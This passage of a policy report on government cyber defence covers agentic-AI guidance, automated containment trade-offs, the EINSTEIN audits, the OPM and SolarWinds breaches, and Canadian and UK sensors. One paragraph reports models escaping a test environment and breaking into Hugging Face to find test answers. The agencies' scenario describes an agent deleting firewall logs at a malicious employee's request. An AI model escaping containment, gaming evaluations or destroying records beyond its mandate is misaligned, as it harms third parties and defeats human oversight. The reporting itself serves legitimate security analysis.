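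### What national cyber agencies advise

Official guidance on AI agents is stricter than the US strategy, which promises rapid adoption. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) jointly with CISA, the US National Security Agency, and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

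In one of the failure scenarios the agencies invented, a company gives an agent permission to change files on all its devices so that it can install updates. A malicious employee asks it to install a security update and clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, destroying records that an investigator would need.

The agencies want operators to rate each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and how easily someone can reverse it. A person should approve actions that could do serious harm if they are mistaken, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Any request to delete logs should wait for a person's approval. The agencies also recommend starting with narrow permissions and widening them as evidence accumulates, and keeping an earlier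 version of the system to return to if the agent starts behaving unpredictably.

Advocates of restraint also argue that agents should stop and consult a person when they are uncertain. This is sound for an agent that books meetings but less clearly safe for one that defends a network, because stopping protects the network only if somebody is available to take over. If a defensive agent stops at three in the morning and nobody reads its message until nine, the intruder has six more hours.

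The low-risk rule is also hard to apply to security operations. Even an agent that only reads alerts and cannot break anything carries some risk, because the logs may contain sensitive information and a wrongly closed alert can let an attack continue. A strict reading would exclude much of the triage that CISA officials praised in the same month their agency helped publish the guidance.

The agencies write that current evaluation methods may be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, and that these limits can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. Both points weaken any plan that relies on one round of tests before deployment, and strengthen the case for limiting what an agent can do, in case the tests were wrong.

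In July, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with some of their safeguards deliberately switched off. The models escaped the test environment, partly through a previously unknown software flaw, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, to look for the test's answers. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by repeating its call for human approval, reversible actions and a way to halt agents. In the same statement, it called agents a potential "powerful force multiplier" for defenders and encouraged organisations to keep adopting them, beginning with lower-risk uses.

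For industrial equipment, the six agencies refer readers to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA and partner agencies published in December 2025. CISA and its partners ask operators to understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether it belongs in an industrial setting at all, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safe measures. Caution matters more in a plant than in an office. Staff can reconnect an isolated laptop in minutes, but cutting off a controller may stop a pump or leave an operator unable to see the state of the plant, and some physical damage is irreversible.

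### When waiting for a person costs too much

The strongest objection to these approval rules is that a person may take longer to approve containment than an intruder needs to do serious harm. Axios reported that Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, foresees AI agents fighting on the front lines with people no longer in the loop. Mandia was starting an AI security company at the time, so he has a commercial interest in that future, but his interest doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

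A simple calculation shows when the reply succeeds. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, *H* the extra harm if containment waits for approval, and *C* the cost of interrupting a harmless service. Acting at once is better on average when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose the alert concerns an office laptop. Isolating it by mistake does 1 unit of harm, and leaving an intruder on it while waiting for a person's approval does 20. Automatic isolation is then worthwhile if *p*, the probability that the intrusion is real, is above about 5 per cent. If the alert instead concerns a server that controls a water plant, and a mistaken shutdown does 50 units of harm against the same 20 for delay, *p* must exceed about 71 per cent. A government could reasonably let the same detector isolate the laptop automatically but require a person's approval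 before it shuts down the server.

An agency can also change the formula's inputs. A quick way to undo containment lowers *C*. A duty officer who answers within two minutes lowers *H*, so waiting for approval does little harm. The pre-approved actions that CISA recommends also lower *H*. The calculation assumes that attackers can't trigger alerts on purpose. If they can, they can use automatic containment to switch off services, and the average harm from past mistakes no longer predicts the harm from the next one.

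### The facts in dispute

Advocates of faster response, basic security and limited automation disagree partly about measurable facts. One is whether a particular agency can approve and carry out containment before an intruder does serious harm. Where it can, supporters of human control are right that requiring approval does little harm. Where it can't, they need either pre-approved actions or a very good reason to accept the damage from delay.

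The basics-first view depends on what share of damaging intrusions use known weaknesses, and on how many of those weaknesses organisations will close. The FBI officials assume the share is high, and the record of recent AI-assisted attacks mostly supports them. But it could fall if more attackers get models that discover new flaws, and organisations have long closed disappointingly few of the known ones.

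Sommer and Paxson's doubts depend on how precise a detector is in live use. If nine in ten of its alerts are real attacks, most of their objections to it are weak, and automatic containment is easy to justify for ordinary computers. A person should decide whether to contain even the laptop in the example if only one alert in a thousand is real.

The case for limited automation also depends on human approvers catching the machine's mistakes. An exhausted analyst who approves every request adds delay without improving safety. The six agencies give no figures for how often human approval stops a wrong action.

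## What audits and breaches show about US federal network defence

The arguments over speed, basic security and human approval depend on how defences perform in real agencies. The United States has an unusually full public record of this, because GAO audited EINSTEIN closely and Congress investigated two major breaches that EINSTEIN missed. During those years EINSTEIN matched traffic against known attack patterns, so the record is evidence about a signature system and the institutions that ran it, not about machine learning. It is still relevant because a learned detector would have to work in the same agencies with much the same data.

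### EINSTEIN's three stages

DHS placed EINSTEIN's sensors at the gateways between civilian agencies and the internet. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not take part.

EINSTEIN 1, which dates from 2003, keeps flow records. These list the addresses at each end of a connection, the time and the protocol, but not what the computers sent. If an office computer contacted an unfamiliar foreign server at three in the morning, an analyst could later find a record of the connection.

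EINSTEIN 2 followed in 2009. It compared traffic with signatures and alerted analysts at the US Computer Emergency Readiness Team (US-CERT), a DHS unit whose work CISA later took over.

From 2013, EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated could block traffic as well as report it. Internet service providers ran it in secure facilities, using signs of attack that DHS supplied, some of them classified. If malicious software on an agency computer tried to look up a known hostile address, the provider could redirect it to a safe server. The provider could also quarantine emails with malicious attachments. These automated responses worked only against threats that someone had already identified.

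### What GAO's auditors found

GAO's *Information Security* (2016) is the public version of a report that GAO had circulated privately two months earlier, and it leaves out some technical details. The auditors worked from June 2014 to January 2016. They compared EINSTEIN with federal good practice, including the NIST guide by Scarfone and Mell. They also interviewed DHS staff, three internet service providers and officials at five agencies that had received varying numbers of warnings from DHS. They asked DHS for evidence that EINSTEIN's signatures covered a selection of known flaws and attackers. They did not send test attacks past the sensors, so the audit shows which threats EINSTEIN was equipped to recognise but not how often it recognised them.

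DHS had spent more than $1.2 billion on the programme by the end of fiscal year 2014 and expected the total to reach about $5.7 billion by 2018. The programme had 228 sensors and more than 9,000 signatures, of which about 2,300 were active at any time.

EINSTEIN detected intrusions only by signature. In *The OPM Compromise and the DHS Role in Federal Cybersecurity*, DHS assistant secretary Andy Ozment had told senators that the first two versions identified "abnormal network traffic patterns", but GAO found that EINSTEIN had no model of normal activity to compare traffic with. DHS replied that it had always intended EINSTEIN to be a signature system and that each agency was responsible for its own security. Many agencies already had commercial signature systems, which DHS acknowledged probably had more signatures than EINSTEIN, so EINSTEIN may have added little for them. DHS also couldn't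 adapt the signatures to a small agency with weak defences, because the software required the same ones at every sensor.

The auditors checked 489 known flaws in five common programs, including Adobe Flash and Microsoft Office, and found that EINSTEIN had signatures for only 29, or about 6 per cent. Coverage ranged from 1.2 per cent for one program to 80 per cent for another. When they examined ten common flaws in detail, they judged that EINSTEIN covered one reasonably well, seven partly and two not at all.

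These figures count flaws, not attacks. If attackers mostly used the few flaws that had signatures, EINSTEIN would have caught a much larger share of attacks than 6 per cent. DHS officials also objected that EINSTEIN was meant to stop foreign governments, not to duplicate ordinary security products. It did better by that standard. Of the 12 advanced attackers or campaigns that GAO checked, EINSTEIN covered eight reasonably well and four partly.

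A signature can detect an attack only if the traffic reaches a sensor that can read it. By DHS's own measure, EINSTEIN monitored 88.5 per cent of the internet traffic of 23 large civilian agencies in 2014. Four of the five agencies that GAO visited said that some of their traffic bypassed the sensors. Some travelled over direct links to business partners or other agencies, and some over backup circuits that staff rarely used. In other cases the sensors lacked capacity. The share of traffic monitored is a poor guide to the share of attacks monitored, because an intruder may well prefer an unmonitored link.

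DHS had also deployed no signatures for several types of traffic that did reach the sensors. The public report does not name them. DHS officials said agencies had not told them clearly what kinds of traffic their networks carried, but DHS had not analysed the traffic to find out.

All 23 agencies sent some traffic to the detection sensors, but only five received intrusion prevention, the blocking stage, and only one of those appeared to have fully adopted its email filtering. Intrusion prevention did not yet inspect web content, a common route for attacks. DHS had designed a technically uniform defence but had to negotiate its use with each agency. Some were waiting for their internet provider to offer the service, one doubted that the law allowed it to share sensitive data with DHS, and agencies in general worried about interrupting email and other essential services.

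### Warnings without a measure of success

GAO also followed the warnings DHS sent to the five agencies. DHS had evidence of sending 74 warnings in 2014 that it believed came from EINSTEIN, but the agencies acknowledged receiving only 56. They described 31 of those as timely and useful, ten as not timely or not useful, and seven as false alarms. Another seven were unrelated to EINSTEIN's detections, and one appeared to be a duplicate. DHS asked for feedback on 36 of the 56, and agencies gave it on 15 of those.

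This is a small sample from five agencies, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. It contains only warnings, so it does not show how many intrusions EINSTEIN missed. It is still one of the few published counts of how agencies judged a national defence system's output, and they found just over half the warnings useful.

DHS's own performance measures did not show how many intrusions EINSTEIN missed. They covered the share of traffic it monitored, the share of detected incidents that DHS reported to agencies within 30 minutes, and the share of known malicious traffic it blocked. DHS reported notifying agencies of 259 of 297 incidents within 30 minutes in 2014, with an average time of 18 minutes. But when GAO checked 24 of the notifications behind that figure, DHS could not show that it had sent 12 of them.

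These measures do not show what share of attacks EINSTEIN detected. Monitoring 88.5 per cent of traffic does not mean catching 88.5 per cent of attacks, and blocking most "known" malicious traffic leaves out whatever DHS did not know about. Officials argued that the number of warnings showed EINSTEIN's value, but a system can send many warnings and still miss the worst intrusions. GAO concluded that DHS could not describe the system's value. To estimate a detection rate, DHS would have needed a set of intrusions it knew about independently of EINSTEIN, such as attacks by a red team.

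### What became of the nine recommendations

GAO made nine recommendations, all of which DHS accepted and GAO later closed as implemented. Several mention Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), a DHS programme that gives agencies tools to find weaknesses inside their own networks.

| What GAO asked DHS to do | Outcome that GAO confirmed |
|---|---|
| Determine whether EINSTEIN could detect departures from normal activity | DHS concluded that this was feasible (2018) |
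| Determine whether EINSTEIN could scan the traffic it did not inspect | DHS completed the feasibility study (2018) |
| Link signatures more clearly to public lists of flaws | DHS told analysts how to tag signatures (2016) |
| Consider using CDM's data on weaknesses to write signatures | DHS found the data too general and used other sources (2019) |
| Set a timetable for better notifications that ask for feedback | DHS adopted a standard format with feedback instructions (2019) |
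| Measure the quality, efficiency and accuracy of EINSTEIN's work | DHS began reporting new measures (2019) |
| Define requirements for detecting threats inside networks and in cloud services | DHS wrote them into task orders (2018) |
| Use information about weaknesses when planning what to block | DHS developed a process (2018) |
| Document how agencies should route traffic securely to the sensors | OMB updated the policy on agencies' internet connections (2019) |

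In three of the nine recommendations, GAO asked DHS only to study or consider an option, so DHS could implement the one on anomaly detection without building an anomaly detector. GAO worded that recommendation cautiously, perhaps because it did not know whether the idea would work. A reader who sees only that all nine were marked as implemented could easily think that EINSTEIN had gained the missing capability.

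The new performance measures deserve the same caution. GAO wrote that they included qualitative and quantitative assessments of how well EINSTEIN could fulfil its objectives, but the example it gave, the time taken to combine related events, measures speed. DHS already had a target for that in 2016, when its officials agreed that such targets didn't show whether EINSTEIN was achieving its objectives. Some of the other new measures may have been better.

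In March 2021, more than two years after DHS found anomaly detection feasible, Rob Portman, the senior Republican on the Senate's homeland security committee, was still urging the government to move beyond signature-based detection at the network's edge (Senate Homeland Security Committee, *At HSGAC Hearing, Portman Presses Witnesses*).

### What has replaced EINSTEIN

CISA retired EINSTEIN 2 and EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated in 2024. EINSTEIN 1 still collects flow records, which CISA uses to look for suspicious activity and reconstruct confirmed incidents. CISA describes EINSTEIN 1 as a common baseline, not as agencies' main way to detect intruders. Agencies also use the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) program and a CISA service that handles their internet address lookups.

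The Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) programme monitors the inside of agency networks, which EINSTEIN could not do. According to testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2023), its tools show agencies how their networks operate and protect their most sensitive data. A central dashboard lets CISA see the risks across government, which helps most with basic security.

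CISA also planned a new system for the data, the Cyber Analytics and Data System, and requested $424.9 million for it in its 2024 budget, as Federal News Network (2023) reported. The system was to take over EINSTEIN's analytical tools, core infrastructure and information sharing, according to ExecutiveGov. CISA's *Cyber Analytic and Data System* describes a place where analysts can combine data from many sources and automate parts of their work, so it is better understood as a set of tools for detecting attacks than as a detector. CISA has also been developing a shared log-analysis service, which Federal News Network's *The cyber strategy for America* (2026) called "emerging" in May.

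These changes suit machine learning better than the old design did. Flow records contain no message contents, so signatures for hostile code cannot match them, but a model can learn from them which machines usually communicate and when. CISA plans to apply machine learning to EINSTEIN data in this way. It has published no detection rate for the new arrangement, so nobody outside the agency can compare it with the old one.

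### The theft of personnel records

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on federal employees, including the background investigations of people who need security clearances. Intruders stole about 4.2 million personnel files and the background records of 21.5 million people. They also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, according to SecurityWeek.

In March 2014, a year before the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) found the main intrusion into its network, US-CERT told it that an outside party had seen someone removing data. OPM watched this intruder for two months and then expelled them. During that time, a second intruder logged in with a contractor's credentials, installed malicious software and created another way in, according to a case study by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. OPM did not know about the second intruder when it removed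 the first.

The second intruder entered in May 2014, and OPM noticed about 11 months later, in April 2015. *The OPM hack explained* says that a security engineer examining encrypted traffic on 15 April spotted a regular signal from part of OPM's infrastructure. OPM has always credited its own staff with the discovery. Republican lawmakers suspected instead that a company had found the intruder while demonstrating its product, and the House oversight committee subpoenaed documents to settle the question, as Nextgov's *OPM Head Pledges to Help Resolve Mystery* (2016) reported. On either account, someone looking inside the network, not EINSTEIN, found the intruder.

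At the time, OPM and the Department of the Interior, whose data centre held the stolen personnel files, were running the earlier stages of EINSTEIN but not the blocking stage, as Ozment explained in Nextgov's *Committee Grills DHS Official over EINSTEIN's Failure to Prevent OPM Attack* (2015). The blocking stage would have helped only if DHS had already known the attackers' tools or addresses. Suzanne Spaulding, who led the part of DHS that became CISA, later said that EINSTEIN missed the attack because "it was something we hadn't seen before", according to Federal News Network's *How CISA limited the impact of the SolarWinds attack*. The stolen password also made detection harder, since the first login would have looked like a contractor's.

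EINSTEIN was useful once OPM had found the intruder. OPM shared the signs of the attack, and DHS wrote a signature, searched other agencies' traffic for it, and found a possible intrusion at the Interior data centre. DHS then used EINSTEIN 1's flow records to confirm the theft of the 4.2 million files, as Ozment told the Senate. DHS also loaded the signs into the blocking stage to protect other agencies. A central signature system can therefore use one agency's discovery to defend the rest, but only after someone has discovered the attack.

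Requiring a second proof of identity at login, a more ordinary measure, may have done more to limit the theft. Ozment testified that this had prevented further unauthorised access from January 2015, according to IAPP's *Federal CIO backs OPM director, DHS clarifies breach timeline in OPM hack*. That was three months before anyone knew the intruder was there. The dates don't fit perfectly, because DHS also judged that the intruder remained in the Interior data centre until March, although the last known activity on OPM's own network was in January.

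*The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a House Oversight Committee report, concluded that the breach was preventable and that OPM's leaders had ignored repeated recommendations from the agency's inspector general, whose warnings went back to at least 2005. The chairman's Republican staff wrote the report about an agency in a Democratic administration, and hindsight makes most breaches look preventable, but neither point easily accounts for the long series of warnings.

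OPM eventually deployed a tool from the security company Cylance, which marketed its product as using machine learning to recognise malicious files. The tool found malicious software throughout the computers, according to an engineer quoted in the House report and described in Computer Weekly's *Basic security could have prevented OPM breach says report*. This is weak evidence for such tools, because the account doesn't give the number of false alarms, and staff who already know that they have an intruder will treat alerts more seriously than staff on an ordinary day.

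### SolarWinds

Many federal agencies monitored their networks with Orion, software made by SolarWinds. Attackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022). They planted their own code in an Orion update, which could give them access to the networks of the nearly 18,000 customers that received it. The attackers then chose a smaller number of valuable targets to spy on, as GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* explains. Nine federal agencies were among them.

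FireEye, a private security company, discovered the operation after detecting an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, about 22 months after the first break-in at SolarWinds. The agencies had been exposed only since the compromised update, but none had noticed.

EINSTEIN looked for known threats, and CISA wrote in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden that it was "not designed to detect an unknown threat like the SolarWinds attack". It examined traffic at the edge of the network, while the hostile code arrived inside software that agencies trusted. It also gave little visibility into cloud services or encrypted traffic. According to CyberScoop's *Feds aren’t well prepared to spot SolarWinds-style hacks at agencies*, CISA's acting director Brandon Wales said more than 90 per cent of traffic was encrypted by then. Adding signatures for message contents would have helped little, because the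 sensors could not read most of the traffic.

Wales also said that "there was no intrusion detection system anywhere" that caught the attack. He was defending his agency's programme, and nobody had surveyed all 18,000 customers. But many of them must have had more modern tools than EINSTEIN, probably including anomaly detectors, and the first public discovery came from FireEye. According to Route Fifty's *Senators ask if Einstein, CDM can combat advanced attacks* (2021), Wales said that FireEye had not used an intrusion detection system to find it. He concluded that the government needed to monitor activity inside networks as well as at the edge, where EINSTEIN operated.

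Carolyn Maloney, who chaired the House oversight committee, said the government was still removing the attackers from agencies' networks six months after discovering the intrusion (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2022). Agencies would have had to do this work even if they had a perfect detector.

### The breaches of late 2026

On 1 December 2026, Greig listed federal bodies that had disclosed breaches in recent weeks, including the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the federal courts and the FBI.

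The list is alarming, but it does not measure how well CISA or any particular defence performed. The Defense Department, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence have never taken part in EINSTEIN, and the courts are outside the executive branch that CISA directs. Greig's article does not establish how long each intruder stayed, who found them or whether the attackers used AI. Some of the increase may also come from agencies looking harder or disclosing more. Nextgov reported in October that the FBI had removed an Accenture contractor after a breach with a familiar cause, a missed security update.

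Attackers had obtained AI agents since the previous big federal breaches. CISA had also retired the signature and blocking stages of EINSTEIN and lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025. Blaming the later breaches on only one of these changes would be a guess. A detailed account of each intrusion, with dates of entry and discovery, would allow a much better judgement.

CISA may lose more staff. Axios reported that the administration's budget proposal for next year would cut as much as $707 million from the agency and up to 766 more posts, about a quarter of its staff. At about the same time, the acting director told employees that CISA planned to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" jobs. If 766 posts are a quarter of the staff, CISA has already lost at least a thousand people, so 300 recruits would replace roughly a third of them at best. Axios also reported that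 CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left last year. An industry source said companies were unsure whom to send threat information to. Some of Axios's other sources questioned how well CISA had protected infrastructure even before the cuts, so more staff alone may not be enough.

CISA published a strategy, *CISA 2030*, on 26 October. It has three parts, "defend, harden, prevail", and mostly restates what the agency already does, according to Starks (2026) in *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*. CISA will start reviewing its main services within 60 days, make changes over the following 180 days and report on progress after a year. Nick Andersen, the acting director, wrote that "there is no guarantee that a strong defense will eliminate intrusions" and that CISA must detect intruders quickly, remove them and keep essential operations running.

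Geller (2026) noted in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* that the strategy mentions AI only briefly. The strategy does aim to assess and develop emerging technologies. The review will cover the services that replaced EINSTEIN's retired stages, so it is an opportunity to decide what the agency should measure. DHS took three years after the audit to meet GAO's request for better measures, and CISA now has fewer people to do such work.

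### What each side can fairly claim

Signatures failed in the two cases that mattered most, as advocates of more automation say. OPM's intruder stayed for 11 months and the SolarWinds attackers went undetected for longer, so detection was delayed far more than response. These cases therefore offer little support for the argument for responding at machine speed, because automatic containment saves minutes or hours after an alert, and there was no alert. The case for new detectors is stronger, since a model of normal activity might have detected the regular signal that OPM's engineer saw. Nobody has shown that one would have, and a detector at EINSTEIN's sensors would still have missed the traffic that bypassed them.

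The OPM breach is good evidence for putting basic security first. The agency had years of warnings, the intruder used a stolen login, and requiring a second proof of identity appears to have ended the intruder's access to its main network. The SolarWinds breach is much weaker evidence for that view, because customers who followed the standard advice to install updates promptly installed the attackers' code. Careful limits on what the Orion software could reach might have reduced the damage, but the usual security checklist would not have kept the attackers out.

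The record contains less evidence for limiting automated action. EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated was the only automated response that GAO examined, and the audit does not report how often it blocked something harmless. Only five of 23 agencies had the protection, partly because agencies feared it would disrupt email, so caution also left some agencies without it. The better argument for restraint is the lack of measurement. DHS spent more than $1.2 billion on a system whose rules it could read line by line, and still could not say what share of attacks the system caught. Measuring that would be harder for a model whose decisions are difficult to explain, and a government has little basis for letting such a model disconnect computers by itself until somebody has measured its mistakes.

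## What other governments have published about their defences

Canada is the closest comparison with the United States. Its central system also monitors traffic between government departments and the internet, but some of its automated blocking uses machine learning. Three independent bodies have examined the system. The United Kingdom adopted some of Canada's sensors in 2020, but assessors later found weak monitoring across UK government departments.

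### How Canada's central defence works

The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's electronic intelligence agency, also defends federal networks, mainly through its Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Another department, Shared Services Canada, runs much of the government's computing, including a common internet gateway called the Enterprise Internet Service.

CSE has developed three types of sensor. It first deployed network sensors, which copy traffic passing through internet gateways, across dozens of federal bodies in 2010. Host sensors record activity on laptops and servers. CSE tried these on its own network in 2012 and first used them elsewhere in 2014. Cloud sensors, which collect activity logs from cloud services, followed in 2019. By September 2024, host sensors were running on about 770,000 devices, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Cyber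 Security of Government Networks and Systems* (2025). With host sensors, CSE can see activity inside departments, which EINSTEIN could not do from the edge of agencies' networks.

The sensors look for both known threats (signature detection) and behaviour that departs from what CSE expects (anomaly detection). According to *Part III* of a 2021 special report by the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, when CSE finds a new threat in one department, it sends the signs of that threat to sensors in the others. Preset triggers can then block a connection at the gateway or remove malicious software from a computer without waiting for an analyst. CSE calls this automated response "dynamic defence".

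The clearest public description of the machine learning comes from the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), an independent body that reviews Canada's intelligence activities. According to NSIRA's *Communications Security Establishment’s Network-Based Solutions and Related CS/IA Activities*, dynamic defence uses machine learning to recognise malicious patterns, such as computer-generated domain names (the readable addresses of sites). Some malicious software generates large numbers of new names to find the server that controls it, so a list of known bad addresses is soon out of date. But the generated names often look unlike names that people choose, and a model can learn the difference. Sommer and Paxson recommended narrow targets like this one. Engineers can collect plenty of examples, and a mistake will usually block only one obscure address.

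NSIRA's review covered August 2019 to June 2021, so the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) may use machine learning more widely now. In its 2025–26 annual report, CSE wrote that AI was strengthening its threat analysis and cyber defence, and that its researchers had built datasets to check how models behave before using them. It gave more detail about a tool that translates over 200 languages for intelligence analysts, but that tool is not evidence about using AI to detect intruders.

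### What the reviewers tested

NSIRA and the auditors both said they had not tested how well the sensors work. NSIRA saw no sign that the sensors were ineffective, and it saw cases where their information helped CSE respond to an attack. The auditors ran no penetration tests, yet they called the central services "a strong and proven line of defence". They cited, among other evidence, the number of events the sensors had blocked and the UK's adoption of some of the sensors. The UK's adoption is some evidence of quality, since British specialists presumably examined the sensors first, but it doesn't show what share of intrusions the sensors catch.

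The parliamentary committee gave the most positive assessment. In *Part V* of its report, it concluded that where other states had fallen victim to attacks, Canada had "either blocked the attacks or limited their worst effects". The committee took its table of results from CSE's own documents, and it wrote the report before a serious intrusion at Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, in the winter of 2023–24.

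The auditors found that 85 of 204 federal organisations had to use both CSE's sensors and the Enterprise Internet Service. All 85 had sensors, but 22 were not using the internet service. The other 119, such as state-owned companies and small agencies, could choose whether to use them, and 76 used at least one type of sensor. In total, 161 of the 204 organisations, or 79 per cent, had some protection from CSE. That is a much larger share than in the US, where five of 23 large agencies received EINSTEIN's blocking stage. However, an organisation with one type of sensor may not have it on every machine, and neither CSE nor Shared Services Canada had a complete list of the machines.

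The auditors asked 13 of the exempt organisations why they stayed out. Some feared that central monitoring would threaten their independence from government. Others wanted services that fitted their needs better, or complained about support and maintenance. The 13 were not a representative sample, but their reasons resemble the US agencies' doubts about EINSTEIN.

Canada also struggled to automate more. In April 2017, Shared Services Canada began developing a SIEM system that would gather events from across its networks and respond automatically to the attacks it detected. The department planned to finish by March 2023, but the work fell behind schedule, partly because it had trouble finding a qualified supplier. The budget rose from C$72.7 million to C$144.3 million, and in June 2024 the department put the project on hold until it could get more money. A separate project to list and monitor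 the government's devices also began in 2017 and will take until at least 2027.

Canada accepted the argument for faster, automated defence but failed to install it for most of a decade. Because of the delay, Shared Services Canada could not monitor every suspicious event on the systems it managed, and it sent CSE only some of the events CSE was supposed to analyse. That analysis cost CSE about C$16.9 million over three years and an estimated C$13.8 million in the fourth year, more than twice the earlier annual average.

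### Trillions of blocked events

The most impressive Canadian figures are counts of blocked events. CSE's daily count rose from 282 million in 2015–16 to 1.3 billion in 2019–20. In 2023–24, its network sensors blocked about 6.6 billion events a day, or 2.4 trillion over the year. The Enterprise Internet Service, which includes those sensors, blocked about 18 billion a day over a slightly later period.

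Nobody can derive a detection rate from these numbers, because they leave out the attacks that got through. The auditors also wrote that CSE's figure ranged from simple network scans to sophisticated attacks, and one person's automatic scan can produce thousands of blocked connections. Part of the increase may come from wider monitoring. CSE had 3.6 times as many host sensors in 2019–20 as in 2015–16, while the daily count of blocked traffic grew 4.6 times. The full audit refers to "suspicious cyber security events", but a graphic in the shorter summary by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada labels the same 6.6 trillion "threats".

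Another of CSE's counts fell sharply when CSE changed a definition. Before 2018, CSE recorded any collected email with at least one end in Canada as a private communication, so it reported retaining hundreds of thousands of them. It then adopted a narrower definition, because most of these emails contained only malicious code and text meant to trick the recipient. It now reports fewer than 100 a year.

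CSE sends its minister more useful numbers. The parliamentary committee's table has rows for the number of compromises by advanced attackers and the number in which the attackers took data, so ministers can see whether known compromises are becoming more or less common. The government removed those figures from the public version. The table has no row for harmless traffic that the system blocked by mistake.

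CSE's latest annual report includes a figure that is closer to a measure of detection. In 2025–26, CSE's cyber security centre handled 1,528 incidents at federal institutions and identified 1,094 of them itself, about 72 per cent. The institutions reported the other 434. This might suggest that the sensors find most intrusions before the victims do.

But the centre also identified about 70 per cent of the incidents it handled outside the federal government (1,188 of 1,688), where it has far fewer sensors. Provinces and territories account for only about 5 per cent of its sensors. The centre must have found many of those incidents in other ways, such as through foreign intelligence or warnings from partners. In October 2025, for instance, a partner organisation told the centre that a hacking group claimed to have entered a Quebec water treatment plant. If the centre identifies nearly the same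 share of incidents with and without dense monitoring, that share is weak evidence of what the sensors add. It also excludes incidents that neither the centre nor the victim noticed.

### Intrusions that tested Canada

Canada's best and oldest evidence that central monitoring works is a discovery CSE made soon after it connected its network sensors to the government's shared network in 2010. By monitoring the traffic, CSE found that Chinese state-sponsored intruders were already inside the Treasury Board Secretariat and the finance department.

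The later cases were less favourable, mostly because the intruders were in places the central defences did not cover.

| Organisation | When CSE or the department found the intruder | Published time undetected | Behind the common gateway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council | June 2014 | None in the committee's account | No |
| Department of National Defence (one network) | 2017 | None in the committee's account | No |
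| A state-owned company | 2020 | None in the committee's account | No |
| Global Affairs Canada | January 2024 | About 25 to 35 days | Not established |

At the National Research Council, the intruders got in through deceptive emails aimed at its staff, stole more than 40,000 files and used their access to get into other government organisations. Repairs cost an estimated C$100 million or more and took years. The Defence network ran old, unsupported software without current security updates. The 2020 intruder used its access to the state-owned company to get into several departments. Three months earlier, Shared Services Canada had shut down one department's weak login system, which required only one proof of identity, but departmental officials had the decision reversed. The committee called this a key factor in the attack.

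All three cases support the argument for basic security, and a learned detector at the gateway could not have examined traffic that never passed through it. But the committee chose the cases to illustrate its points, and they include only intruders who were eventually found.

The intrusion at Global Affairs is a better test, because CSE had deployed defensive tools to the department by 2014. The intruder got in through a system that staff in Canada used to connect securely to headquarters in Ottawa. HCAMag's *Global Affairs investigating month-long data breach* reports that the compromise probably began on 20 December 2023 and that the department discovered it on 24 January 2024, 35 days later. IT World Canada's *Canadian government investigating another hack at Global Affairs* describes an email warning anyone who had connected since 30 December, which would make the gap 25 days. Either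 is much shorter than the 11 months that OPM's intruder had. But CSE's tools may not have covered the system the intruder used. The Defence Department also had the tools in 2014, and three years later CSE found an intruder on a Defence network that they did not cover.

The response was slow too. According to the auditors, CSE urgently needed sensitive information from Shared Services Canada to judge how serious the attack was and where it came from. The two organisations lacked complete procedures for sharing it, so requesting and sending it took seven days. The attacked organisation also had trouble reaching Shared Services Canada's experts. National Observer (2024) reported that the department cut remote access on 24 January, but the public dates don't establish whether the seven days came before or after that. If they came before, the government suspected the attack at least a week earlier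 than the reported date of discovery, and spent between 20 and 28 per cent of the intruder's stay waiting for the information. An agreement signed in advance would have shortened that wait, but a better detector would not have.

The auditors reviewed reports on eight attacks between 2022 and 2024 and found similar problems with sharing information. CSE was supposed to provide a common platform for managing incidents, but when the audit period ended in September 2024, it had not set a timetable or requested funding.

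On 25 November 2026, Global Affairs learned of another breach, in which someone had broken into its online export control system (Global Affairs Canada, *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach*, 2026). The breach affected about 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents (iNFOnews.ca, *Export data breach affected 4,600 people, organizations and 125,000 documents*, 2026). Wilson's *Federal cyberattack disrupts military hiring, exposes export files* (2026) describes the breach as AI-assisted and reports that a cyberattack also disrupted military recruitment. Judging the sensors would require an account of when the intruder entered and what the sensors recorded.

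### The same sensors in Britain

The UK government announced in 2020 that it had improved its defences with CSE's host sensors and had deployed at least 100,000 of them. British departments do not necessarily use Canada's machine learning as well, because NSIRA's published example of it concerns domain names, which mainly involves network traffic, while the UK adopted the sensors that run on individual devices.

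Independent assessors examined 58 critical departmental systems under a new government scheme called GovAssure and found significant gaps. *Government cyber resilience* (2025), by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reports that several basic controls were at low levels of maturity in 2024, including knowing which equipment a department owns, monitoring it for signs of attack, and planning how to respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scores of Critical UK Government IT Systems Have Major Security Holes* quotes the resulting risk as "extremely high".

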